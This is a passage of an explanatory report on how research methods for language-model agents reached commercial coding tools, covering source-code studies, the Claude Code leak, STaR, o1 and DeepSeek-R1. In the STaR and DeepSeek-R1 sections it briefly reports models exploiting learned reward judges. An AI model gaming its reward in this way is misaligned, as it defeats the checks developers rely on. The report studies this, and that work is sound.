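# How published agent planning methods reached commercial AI agents

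## What are agent planning methods, and what counts as reaching a product?

Agent planning methods are techniques for getting a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Some make the model reason in writing before it answers. Others give it tools, have it review its own failures, explore several possible moves, save useful pieces of work for later, or divide a job among several copies of the model. Researchers at universities and technology companies published the best-known methods between 2021 and 2024, often with code that anyone could download. Companies now sell agents that do much the same things, most visibly in programming. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all read a codebase, edit it and run its tests. This resemblance alone doesn't show whether the products took anything from the papers.

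### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, one small chunk (a token) at a time. On its own, the model can only write text, so it can't open a file or run a test. An agent adds software that acts on what the model writes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of Codex CLI, follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model can then request more commands or edits until it writes a message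 to the user instead of another tool call. This cycle is the agent loop, and it can repeat hundreds of times for a single request.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that the prompt has to carry the whole history because the model retains nothing between calls. The history can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle in one call. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Valente's own agent, a small teaching program called Ark, uses a cruder method. It resends only the last four steps and a summary of which files and searches it has already been through.

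The term "planning" is used loosely. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) distinguishes explicit planning, where the model writes out a plan of several steps and then follows it, from implicit planning, where the model chooses only the next step each time until it finishes. Codex allows both, since its loop proceeds one step at a time and one of its built-in tools lets the model write and update a task plan.

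The loop takes little code (18 lines in Ark), and most of an agent's software surrounds it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, uses "scaffold" for all the code around the model. This includes the loop, the tool definitions, the record of what has happened so far, and the strategy for filling the context window. Many writers in 2026 say "harness" instead. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what the software assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the program that then runs it, but in practice the two overlap because the running program keeps reassembling the scaffold. The boundary between software and model is clearer. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Claude Code's documentation describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude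 as the model inside.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model decides what to do next. If a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance, the guide calls the system a workflow. At an Anthropic conference, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted down the company's shorter definition, "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The distinction between agents and workflows matters for tracing methods because a workflow can use a paper's idea, such as "draft, criticise, redraft", without the model ever deciding that something needs criticism.

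### Prompt, scaffold and weights

A developer who wants an agent to behave differently can change the prompt, the scaffold or the model itself. While building Ark, Valente changed the prompt and the scaffold but left the model as its maker had supplied it. The model sometimes proposed edits to files it had never read, so Valente added an instruction to the prompt to read every file before changing it. The model also miscounted lines when it wrote out its edits, which made otherwise correct edits fail, so Valente added code to the scaffold that recounts the lines before applying the edit.

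Changing the model means changing its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general move in this direction, from "pipeline-based" agents to "model-native" ones. In the paper's notation, $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$. A pipeline-based agent's action is $a = f(\pi_\theta)$, where $f$ is the prompts and code that developers have wrapped around the model. A model-native agent has no $f$, so its behaviour is $\pi_\theta$. This is an idealisation, since something still has to run the commands.

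Chain-of-thought prompting shows how much $f$ can do while $\theta$ stays fixed. The developer puts a few worked examples $E$ in front of a question $q$. The model continues the pattern, writing out reasoning $R$ before its answer $a$, which it may not do without the examples. The developer now draws both $R$ and $a$ from $P_\theta(R, a \mid E, q)$, instead of drawing only $a$ from $P_\theta(a \mid q)$.

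To make the behaviour stick, a company can fine-tune the model on examples, meaning that it continues the training on a collection of good transcripts until the model imitates them. Someone has to supply the transcripts, and Sang and colleagues point out that complete records of how to do a long task, such as researching and writing a report, are expensive to produce and rare in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning gets around this. The model attempts the task many times, a program or a person scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Formally it looks for

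$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\mathcal{R}(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is one complete attempt and $\mathcal{R}(\tau)$ its score. Nobody has to demonstrate the steps. It's enough to recognise success, for instance by running a program's tests.

One method can pass through several of these stages. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used only prompting to get a large model to alternate between reasoning and action, then fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 of the successful transcripts.

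### The main families of methods

The methods in the table below all appeared within twenty months, and none initially required changing a model's weights. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked examples to the prompts of existing models. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was designed to help agents learn from failure through written feedback, "not by updating weights". *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a pretrained model, and *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) queried OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to its internals.

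Role-play teams did the same with several prompts at once. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (May 2023) described an early system, CAMEL, in which a person gives two copies of a model suitable roles, and the copy playing the user then assigns tasks to the copy playing the assistant. *ChatDev* (2023) and *MetaGPT* (2023) applied role play to whole software teams.

| First published | Method | Paper | In one line | What it changes |
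|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought | Wei and colleagues | The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. | Prompt |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Yao and colleagues | The model alternates written reasoning with actions and sees each result before going on. | Prompt and loop |
| March 2023 | Reflexion | Shinn and colleagues | After a failed attempt the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold supplies the note on the next try. | Scaffold |
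| May 2023 | Tree of Thoughts | Yao and colleagues | The model proposes and rates several next steps, and a search program continues from the best or backs up. | Scaffold |
| May 2023 | Voyager | Wang and colleagues | An agent playing Minecraft saves programs that worked and reuses them in later tasks. | Scaffold |
| July and August 2023 | Role-play teams | *ChatDev*, *MetaGPT* | Copies of a model with different job titles work on one project by passing messages. | Prompts and scaffold |

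Because these methods required little or no training, many people could try them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) raised this as a governance concern, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model but a much wider range of people can improve an existing one.

### Four routes into a product

Products rarely contain a paper's whole method. Rombaut calls ReAct and Reflexion algorithmic paradigms rather than scaffold architectures. Turning "interleave thoughts and actions" into working software takes much more code, including code to register tools, shorten long histories and switch between models. Also, 11 of the 13 agents in that study combine more than one basic pattern. To say whether a product contains Reflexion, one must therefore first specify the form it might take there, and there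 are four main possibilities.

A planning method can reach a product as code if a company imports the researchers' library or pastes parts of it into its own program. This route should leave the clearest traces. However, in *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that none runs on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain or AutoGen. That doesn't rule out smaller borrowings. They also found that Codex had copied, word for word, Claude Code's names for its hooks, which are points in the loop where a user's own script can run. These are names rather than code, but an identical list is unlikely to be a coincidence.

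Developers can adopt a method without reusing any code, by reading about it and writing their own version. Ark is a teaching tool, not a product, but its history is unusually well documented. Valente set out to follow the ReAct pattern and also relied on articles in which OpenAI and Anthropic explain how Codex and Claude Code work. A developer can therefore learn the same idea both from a paper and from companies whose agents already work in a similar way, and may credit only one of these sources.

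A method can also reach a product through the model's training. The company trains the model on transcripts that the method produced, or rewards behaviour that developers used to prompt for. The product then shows that behaviour even though no code in its scaffold implements the method. Sang and colleagues interpret the recent history of planning this way, and they describe OpenAI's o1 as the first model to learn, through large-scale reinforcement learning, behaviour that previously had to be prompted. If they're right, inspecting scaffolds will miss much of these methods' influence.

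Finally, people change employers and take what they know with them, including the failed experiments that no paper reports. They can also bring a method to another organization before it is public. For example, Shunyu Yao of Princeton, the first author of both ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, did the ReAct work during an internship at Google, with Google researchers as co-authors. This route overlaps with the others, since a new hire still passes on knowledge by writing code, arguing for an idea or designing a training run. It counts as a separate route because it could work even if nobody published anything.

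The rival explanation for any resemblance is independent invention, where separate groups reach the same idea without one learning it from the other. For example, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate a software company, came out a month apart, and Barbaste and colleagues describe ChatDev as an independent development. Independent invention is most likely where the task leaves little choice. Rombaut found that every agent that let the model act for itself could read, search, edit and execute code, but developers don't need a paper to know that a coding agent must open files. The 13 agents in the study varied more where the problem allowed more choice, using seven different strategies to shorten a long history.

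A shared feature is therefore weak evidence of borrowing if the task forces it and much stronger evidence if it is arbitrary. Barbaste and colleagues write that Deep Agents, an agent from the framework company LangChain, "independently converges" on the conventions of the coding agents they studied, including subagents (helpers that each take one part of a task) and instruction files named SKILL.md. This example is only half convincing, because two teams could easily both think of subagents, but it's hard to believe that they both thought of that filename.

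### Three separate questions

Whether an idea reached a product is a historical question that code, credits and testimony can settle. But even a well-documented borrowing leaves most of what people want to know unanswered.

Testing whether a method made the product better requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, using the same model throughout. Rombaut complains that earlier studies of agent behaviour ran different agents on different models, which made it impossible to tell whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference. A gain measured in such a controlled experiment can be expressed in common units, such as Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement.

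It is even harder to tell whether publication made the improvement come sooner, because this requires estimating when the capability would have reached users if the researchers had not published. The time between the actual date and that later date is called the counterfactual acceleration. It can be close to zero even for a method that every product credits, if someone else was about to build the same thing.

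In a hypothetical case, a university group publishes a method in which an agent lists every file it expects to change before it edits anything. An engineer at a software company reads the paper, writes a version for the company's coding agent and thanks the researchers in the release notes, so the idea clearly reached a product. In the company's test on 200 bug reports, the agent fixes 120 without the list and 134 with it, a gain of seven percentage points. But another team at the company had already built nearly the same feature in response to complaints about unexpected edits, without having seen the paper. That team had planned to release it three weeks later, so publication brought the improvement forward by three weeks.

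A year later, the company's newer model makes such lists without being prompted, and the agent fixes just as many bugs with the feature switched off. The release notes still credit the paper. The paper influenced the newer model only if the company trained that model on transcripts from the older agent, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

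## How can anyone tell where a closed product got its ideas?

People outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to infer where a feature of those companies' agents came from. They can draw on what the companies publish, what users can extract from the software on their own computers, and what employees choose to disclose. Most of this evidence is about the scaffold, with very little about the model's training.

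### What companies publish about their agents

Engineering posts are the easiest place to start. Bolin's account of the Codex loop explains how OpenAI assembles each prompt. Anthropic published four articles on agent design between December 2024 and September 2025, and Barbaste and colleagues found that the advice in them closely matches the design of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral. But a company chooses what to explain and doesn't have to say where an idea came from. Engineers at rival companies could also read Anthropic's articles, so a feature in Codex that resembles a 2023 paper may have come from Anthropic's advice instead, or from neither source.

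Outsiders can learn a surprising amount about how a product is built from its documentation. For *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), researchers mapped the architecture of five agents from READMEs, design documents and public discussions before they opened any code. They then traced each part to the files that implement it. With a closed product, outsiders can do only the first step because they can't read the code.

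A system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model, is closer to the working product. If it includes an instruction to plan before editing, prompting is at least part of the reason the agent plans. A missing instruction is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the behaviour in training or the developers may have moved the rule into the software. Barbaste and colleagues saw the second happen between April and July 2026, when OpenAI took a rule against committing code out of its newest Codex prompts and used feature flags (configuration switches) instead.

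Some companies publish the whole client, the program that runs on the user's computer. Noles (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* that OpenAI described Codex CLI in May 2025 as a "lightweight open-source coding agent". Copied code is especially easy to trace in open projects. For example, Rombaut found that the developers of DARS-Agent, a research agent that uses tree search, built it on a 700-line copy of another agent's main class.

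An open client still leaves much of the product closed. Codex now fetches its prompts for each model from OpenAI's servers, so the public code no longer contains all of its instructions. According to Noles, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for the open-source agent inside Codex CLI. The scaffold therefore influenced the training, but the training tasks, transcripts and scoring rules remain private. Access to a client's source code can also end. Google announced in May 2026 that it would replace Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI, which it ships without source code.

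Developers sometimes credit their sources in code comments. In Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, Barbaste and colleagues found comments that credit four other agents for particular features. Such comments are about as direct as evidence gets, but they usually name only the immediate source. If the developers of one of those four agents had taken the idea from a paper, the comment in Hermes wouldn't show it. This kind of evidence is rarely available for closed products, because companies normally strip out comments before they ship a program.

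### The exposure of Claude Code's source

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. It normally publishes only a compressed version of the code, which computers can run but people struggle to read. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, points out that anyone willing to search that version could still find much of the system prompt.

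On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that connects compressed code to the original, in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Chaofan Shou quickly noticed it, and copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. The Hacker News (2026) put the size at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) reports that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

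The archive let people read the scaffold's code, including the loop, the tools, the permission system and the management of context and subagents. It didn't include the model's weights, as Nolan noted, and a client program wouldn't contain Claude's training data or Anthropic's server software either. Someone with the archive could therefore check whether the scaffold makes the model write a note after a failed attempt, as in Reflexion, but not whether Anthropic had trained Claude on transcripts of agents doing so. The archive also covers only one version, without the dated record of changes that a public repository keeps, so it's a poor guide to when a feature was added or who proposed it.

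### Two studies of source code

Rombaut's study, from April 2026, leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. From 22 candidates, Rombaut kept 13 agents that specialised in coding, had readable open-source code and differed enough to be worth comparing. The study describes each agent on 12 dimensions in three groups, which cover how the agent decides what to do next, how it works with tools and code, and how it manages context, memory and models. Rombaut had six of these dimensions in mind from the start and added the rest while reading the code.

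Every description cites file and line numbers in a pinned commit, an exact saved version of the agent's code, which makes the study unusually easy to check. So far the main check is by Rombaut, who worked alone with substantial help from AI coding assistants. Of 296 claims rechecked against the code, 267 held up and 19 needed correcting, mostly because line numbers had shifted. Rombaut left the other 10 unchanged as minor simplifications.

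For tracing planning methods, a bigger problem is that Rombaut left prompts out of the study to keep it manageable. Chain-of-thought and ReAct both began as ways of writing prompts. The study can identify a loop or retry mechanism that resembles a paper's, but it would miss borrowed instructions.

In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues published a comparison of eleven systems on seven dimensions: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, work with other agents, and ways for users to extend the product. Four of the systems (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe) are provider-native, meaning that the company that trains the model also builds the agent. They had already examined eight of the eleven in April, so they could compare two versions of each, about three months apart, and date some changes to within a quarter.

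Claude Code is one of those eight, but the newest source code the researchers had for it was the March snapshot. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206 by July, and the researchers followed the later changes through its release notes, which they rightly didn't treat as evidence of what the code does. They call this the least reproducible part of their study, since anyone can download the other ten systems from public repositories.

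Both studies examined the agents' code but did not test their performance on a common set of tasks, so they can show that a feature exists but not how often people use it or whether it helps. Both also deal almost entirely with coding agents, and their findings may not hold for agents that handle customer service or write research reports. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) covers a wider range, with 70 agent projects of many kinds. But Hu fixed the list eight days before the Claude Code exposure and relied on public technical material wherever the source wasn't fully visible. Hu also looked at each project at only one point in time, so the study can show that two projects share a design but not which had it first.

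### Evidence about training, people and dates

Some companies let anyone download a model's weights and publish a technical report with them. These reports can describe how the company produced its training data, and they are among the few public sources on methods that reach a product through training. For example, Barbaste and colleagues point to Lingma SWE-GPT, whose developers trained a model jointly with the process its agent follows to fix software. The weights alone would not have revealed this. Alibaba and Moonshot AI now pair their open-weight models with their own open-source coding agents, so outsiders can study more of how the model and agent work together than they can with Claude. However, Alibaba's methods for training Qwen are at best a hint about how Anthropic trained Claude.

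Patent applications have filing dates, named inventors and detailed descriptions, so they can show that a company had an idea by a certain date. But they normally become public 18 months after filing, and companies patent many things they never ship. The papers listed in a patent aren't a reliable list of influences either, because lawyers and patent examiners add references to document what was already known.

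Interviews could fill the largest gap, since only the people who built a feature know what they had been reading. Barbaste and colleagues say interviewing engineers at each company is the right way to find out why rival agents match Anthropic's advice, but they didn't conduct any interviews. The answers should be treated with caution because engineers often can't discuss unreleased work, and someone who first heard an idea in conversation may later remember having read the paper.

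Dates can rule out influence, because a team can't learn from work that nobody has yet shared with it, but they rarely do so here. The 13 agents in Rombaut's study came out between June 2023 and March 2025, and by June 2023 researchers had already published chain-of-thought, ReAct, Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts and Voyager. The dates therefore allow for influence in almost every case, but they don't establish it, partly because a company may have had the idea and used the feature internally for a year before releasing it.

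### How much a missing credit or a shared feature is worth

A clue is worth more the more its probability differs between a team that borrowed an idea and a team that reached it independently. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid I)},$$

where $B$ means that the team borrowed the idea, $I$ that it got there independently, and $E$ is the clue.

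Suppose borrowing and independent invention look equally likely at first, and only one in twenty products built on a paper publicly credits it. Finding no credit then lowers the probability of borrowing only from 50% to about 49%, because 95% of borrowers and all independent inventors would give none. The one-in-twenty figure is made up, but the real rate is probably low. Software doesn't come with a bibliography, and a company may see no benefit in publicizing what it borrowed. The most successful methods may get the fewest credits, since engineers stop associating a standard technique with any particular source.

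A product's resemblance to a published method can be weak evidence that its team borrowed the idea. If every team that borrowed the idea has a certain feature, but 80% of independent teams would have built it too, finding that feature raises the probability of borrowing only from 50% to about 56%. If only 1% of independent teams would have built it, the probability rises to 99%. An unusual filename that appears in both can therefore be stronger evidence than a shared architecture that many teams would have arrived at on their own.

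Broad labels make it especially easy to find a resemblance between an agent and a paper, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Rombaut points out that an agent that searches a tree of possible fixes and an agent that only retries after a failed test both qualify as "tool-using, planning, reflective" in the usual surveys.

Even an exact match may not show where a product got its ideas. Pi, an open-source agent, copies the opening of Claude Code's prompt and the capitalisation of its tool names so that it can run on a user's Claude subscription. Its developers knew Claude Code, but the copying is not evidence of where they got the rest of their design.

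A match between a product and published advice doesn't prove that the advice influenced the product. Barbaste and colleagues write in one place that every commercial provider has "followed" Anthropic's advice to avoid general-purpose agent frameworks, but elsewhere they leave open whether the advice had any effect. The second position is better, because a team that had never seen the advice might also have preferred to write its own loop.

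### A scale of evidence

Four grades of evidence are enough to separate the cases that come up most often.

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit | The developers name their source in code, documentation, a report or an interview. | Influence on that feature, though perhaps not the idea's original source |
| Same mechanism plus a documented link | The steps match, and separate evidence connects the two, such as an author who joined the team or a distinctive name that both use. | Probable influence |
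| Same mechanism only | The steps match, but nothing else connects the two. | Borrowing and independent invention both remain plausible |
| Loose resemblance | Only the general idea or the label matches. | No conclusion |

Each grade applies to a single feature, since one product can contain a credited borrowing next to something its developers worked out alone.

Hermes is an easy case. When a model tries to replace a passage in a file, the passage it quotes often differs slightly from the real text, so Hermes has nine strategies for finding the intended passage. A comment in Hermes's code credits OpenCode, another open-source agent, for this part, and OpenCode's own nine strategies support that credit.

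The more basic technique of exact string replacement is harder to grade. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the scaffold swaps one for the other. Rombaut found versions of it in five of the 13 agents and in one passage attributes this to a "common discovery" by independent developers, but later leaves open whether they discovered it or imitated successful designs. Developers have a good practical reason to converge on it, because models are better at quoting text than at counting lines. This evidence supports only the grade "same mechanism".

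Of the five, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless all use the tool name `str_replace_editor`. Separate teams would be unlikely to come up with that name independently, so these three move up to "same mechanism plus a documented link". The shared name doesn't show who borrowed from whom, but Agentless uses it in the part of its code that calls Anthropic's models, so Anthropic may be the common source. Codex CLI and Moatless Tools use other names, so their grade stays at "same mechanism only".

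## How did chain-of-thought go from a prompt to a trained ability?

Reasoning models now write out long chains of intermediate steps without being asked. In January 2022, a developer who wanted such steps usually had to include an example of them in the prompt. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. An ordinary prompt puts a solved example before the question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is given as 11. With this prompt, the model answered 27. A chain-of-thought prompt uses the same example but includes the working, in which 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. With that prompt, the model wrote out its steps in the same format, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

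Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five math benchmarks. They tested five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, UL2 and Codex). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, the examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. OpenAI's Codex improved even more, from 19.7% to 63.1%.

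Chain-of-thought prompting made small models worse. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models generally wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results a 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 9.6% to 29.9%, so that figure is only a rough guide.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more room to compute. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as the 6.5% it got with ordinary prompting. It scored 14.3% when it wrote the reasoning before the answer, but only 6.1% when the reasoning came afterward. So at least for LaMDA, the content of the steps mattered, and they had to come before the answer.

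### Scratchpads, one sentence and a vote

Researchers trained models to write out their steps before chain-of-thought prompting had a name. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't spend longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. They therefore fine-tuned models on problems with the intermediate steps written into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the written steps were to add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8. When evaluating polynomials, a fine-tuned model scored 50.7% with the scratchpad and 31.8% without it.

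This required a known procedure for generating the steps, which exists for addition but not for most questions. Nye and colleagues also tried putting just four worked polynomials into the prompt of a larger model, which raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. That is already very close to chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues cite the work, and Maarten Bosma of Google co-wrote both papers. Wei and colleagues mainly made the method more general by writing the steps as ordinary sentences, which could be about anything.

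A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then fed the resulting text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract a final answer. With an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. It didn't help on commonsense questions. The result suggests that large models could already reason in steps to some extent and mostly needed a cue, and that later training could build on this ability.

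Self-consistency exploits the fact that a model can solve the same problem in different ways. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most common final answer. In symbols, the method picks

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

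where $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$ and $m$ is the number of chains. If 22 of 40 chains for the cafeteria problem end in 9 and the other 18 are split among various mistakes, the answer is 9. The vote needs no training and no second model, but it costs about 40 times as much text, and it only works when answers can be matched against each other. It wouldn't work directly for an essay.

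Kojima and colleagues collected results for all of these prompts on PaLM, which makes them easy to compare.

| Prompt for PaLM 540B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.5% |
| Solved examples without working | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Solved examples with working | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", with a majority vote | 70.1% |
| Solved examples with working, with a majority vote | 74.4% |

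### Training on the model's own reasoning

Fine-tuning takes far more written-out reasoning than a prompt does, and Wei and colleagues suggested generating it synthetically. Two months after their paper first appeared, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented a way to do this. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten examples with reasoning. The model attempts every question with those examples in its prompt. A program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

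The loop gets stuck on questions the model never answers correctly, because they produce no training data. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for reasoning that leads to it, and removed the hint before training. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%.

STaR used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7%, up from 5.8% with direct fine-tuning. The method improved a very weak model, but the result was still not good enough to use as a product.

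STaR matters here more for its form. Zelikman and colleagues showed that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient, meaning the direction in which training moves the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{q} \mathbb{E}_{(R, a) \sim P_\theta}\left[s(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(R, a \mid q)\right],$$

where $q$ is a question, $R$ and $a$ are the reasoning and answer that the model with weights $\theta$ produces for it, and $s(a)$ is the reward. For a wrong answer $s(a)$ is zero, so the attempt has no effect. That is the same as discarding it.

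Zelikman and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting as a source for STaR, and they built their CommonsenseQA prompts by correcting and extending the examples from Wei and colleagues. They also cite an older source, the 2017 reinforcement learning method Expert Iteration. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists more than six published methods that extend STaR, including V-STaR, which also learns from wrong solutions by training a verifier to tell them from right ones.

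Rewarding only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. A chain that goes 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 9 gets full marks because its two mistakes cancel out. On a five-option question, a model that guesses is right about a fifth of the time, and when it is, STaR trains it on the reasoning that came before the guess, even if that reasoning makes no sense. Rewards for single steps, usually called process rewards, would catch these errors. But a simple program can rarely check a step written in ordinary prose, so developers generally train another neural network to score the steps, and the model in training can learn to exploit that network's errors.

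### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version in ChatGPT. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's performance to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. It reports that o1 scored among the top 500 students in the US on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad. In a talk the following month, three contributors to o1 discussed how reinforcement learning develops the model's ability to break problems into smaller steps and correct errors, according to the summary on OpenAI's forum.

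OpenAI has confirmed the behaviour, its name and the general type of training. It hasn't published the algorithm, the problems, the scoring rules or the starting data. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether o1's training began with human-written worked examples, whether OpenAI filtered the model's own attempts as in STaR, or whether it rewarded individual steps.

Accounts of where o1 came from therefore rely partly on interpretation. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggests thinking of o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which he traces to Kojima and colleagues. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with three o1 researchers, instead presents o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of deep reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. These accounts are compatible, because Willison describes what the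 model writes and Sequoia describes how it learned to write it. STaR had already combined the two on a small scale. Neither Willison nor Sequoia identifies which papers the o1 team used.

### DeepSeek-R1's published recipe

Four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a detailed report. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, a more experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been fine-tuned to respond to users.

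1. The training program takes 32 questions and places each in a fixed template, which tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each question, so 512 in total. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens at first, and to twice that after step 8,200.
3. A program scores every attempt. For math it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. It adds a separate reward for using the tags correctly.
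4. The program compares each attempt with the other 15 attempts at the same question and calculates its "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse it did.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

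The formula in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right and all of them use the tags correctly. Ignoring the tag reward, which is then the same for everyone, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they don't differ and the question teaches the model nothing. The right questions are therefore ones that the model can solve sometimes. This also differs from STaR, which ignores wrong attempts instead of pushing the model away from them.

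DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when rechecking a problem. The reward included no term for any of these behaviors. Guo and colleagues also chose not to use neural networks to score whole answers or single steps on reasoning tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

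The report describes these habits as emerging without any explicit teaching, but the template already told the model to reason before it answered, so DeepSeek had built the basic idea of chain-of-thought prompting into every training question. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning from the web, including pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add such text deliberately. Reinforcement learning was therefore probably strengthening patterns already in the model's training data rather than discovering new ones.

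R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

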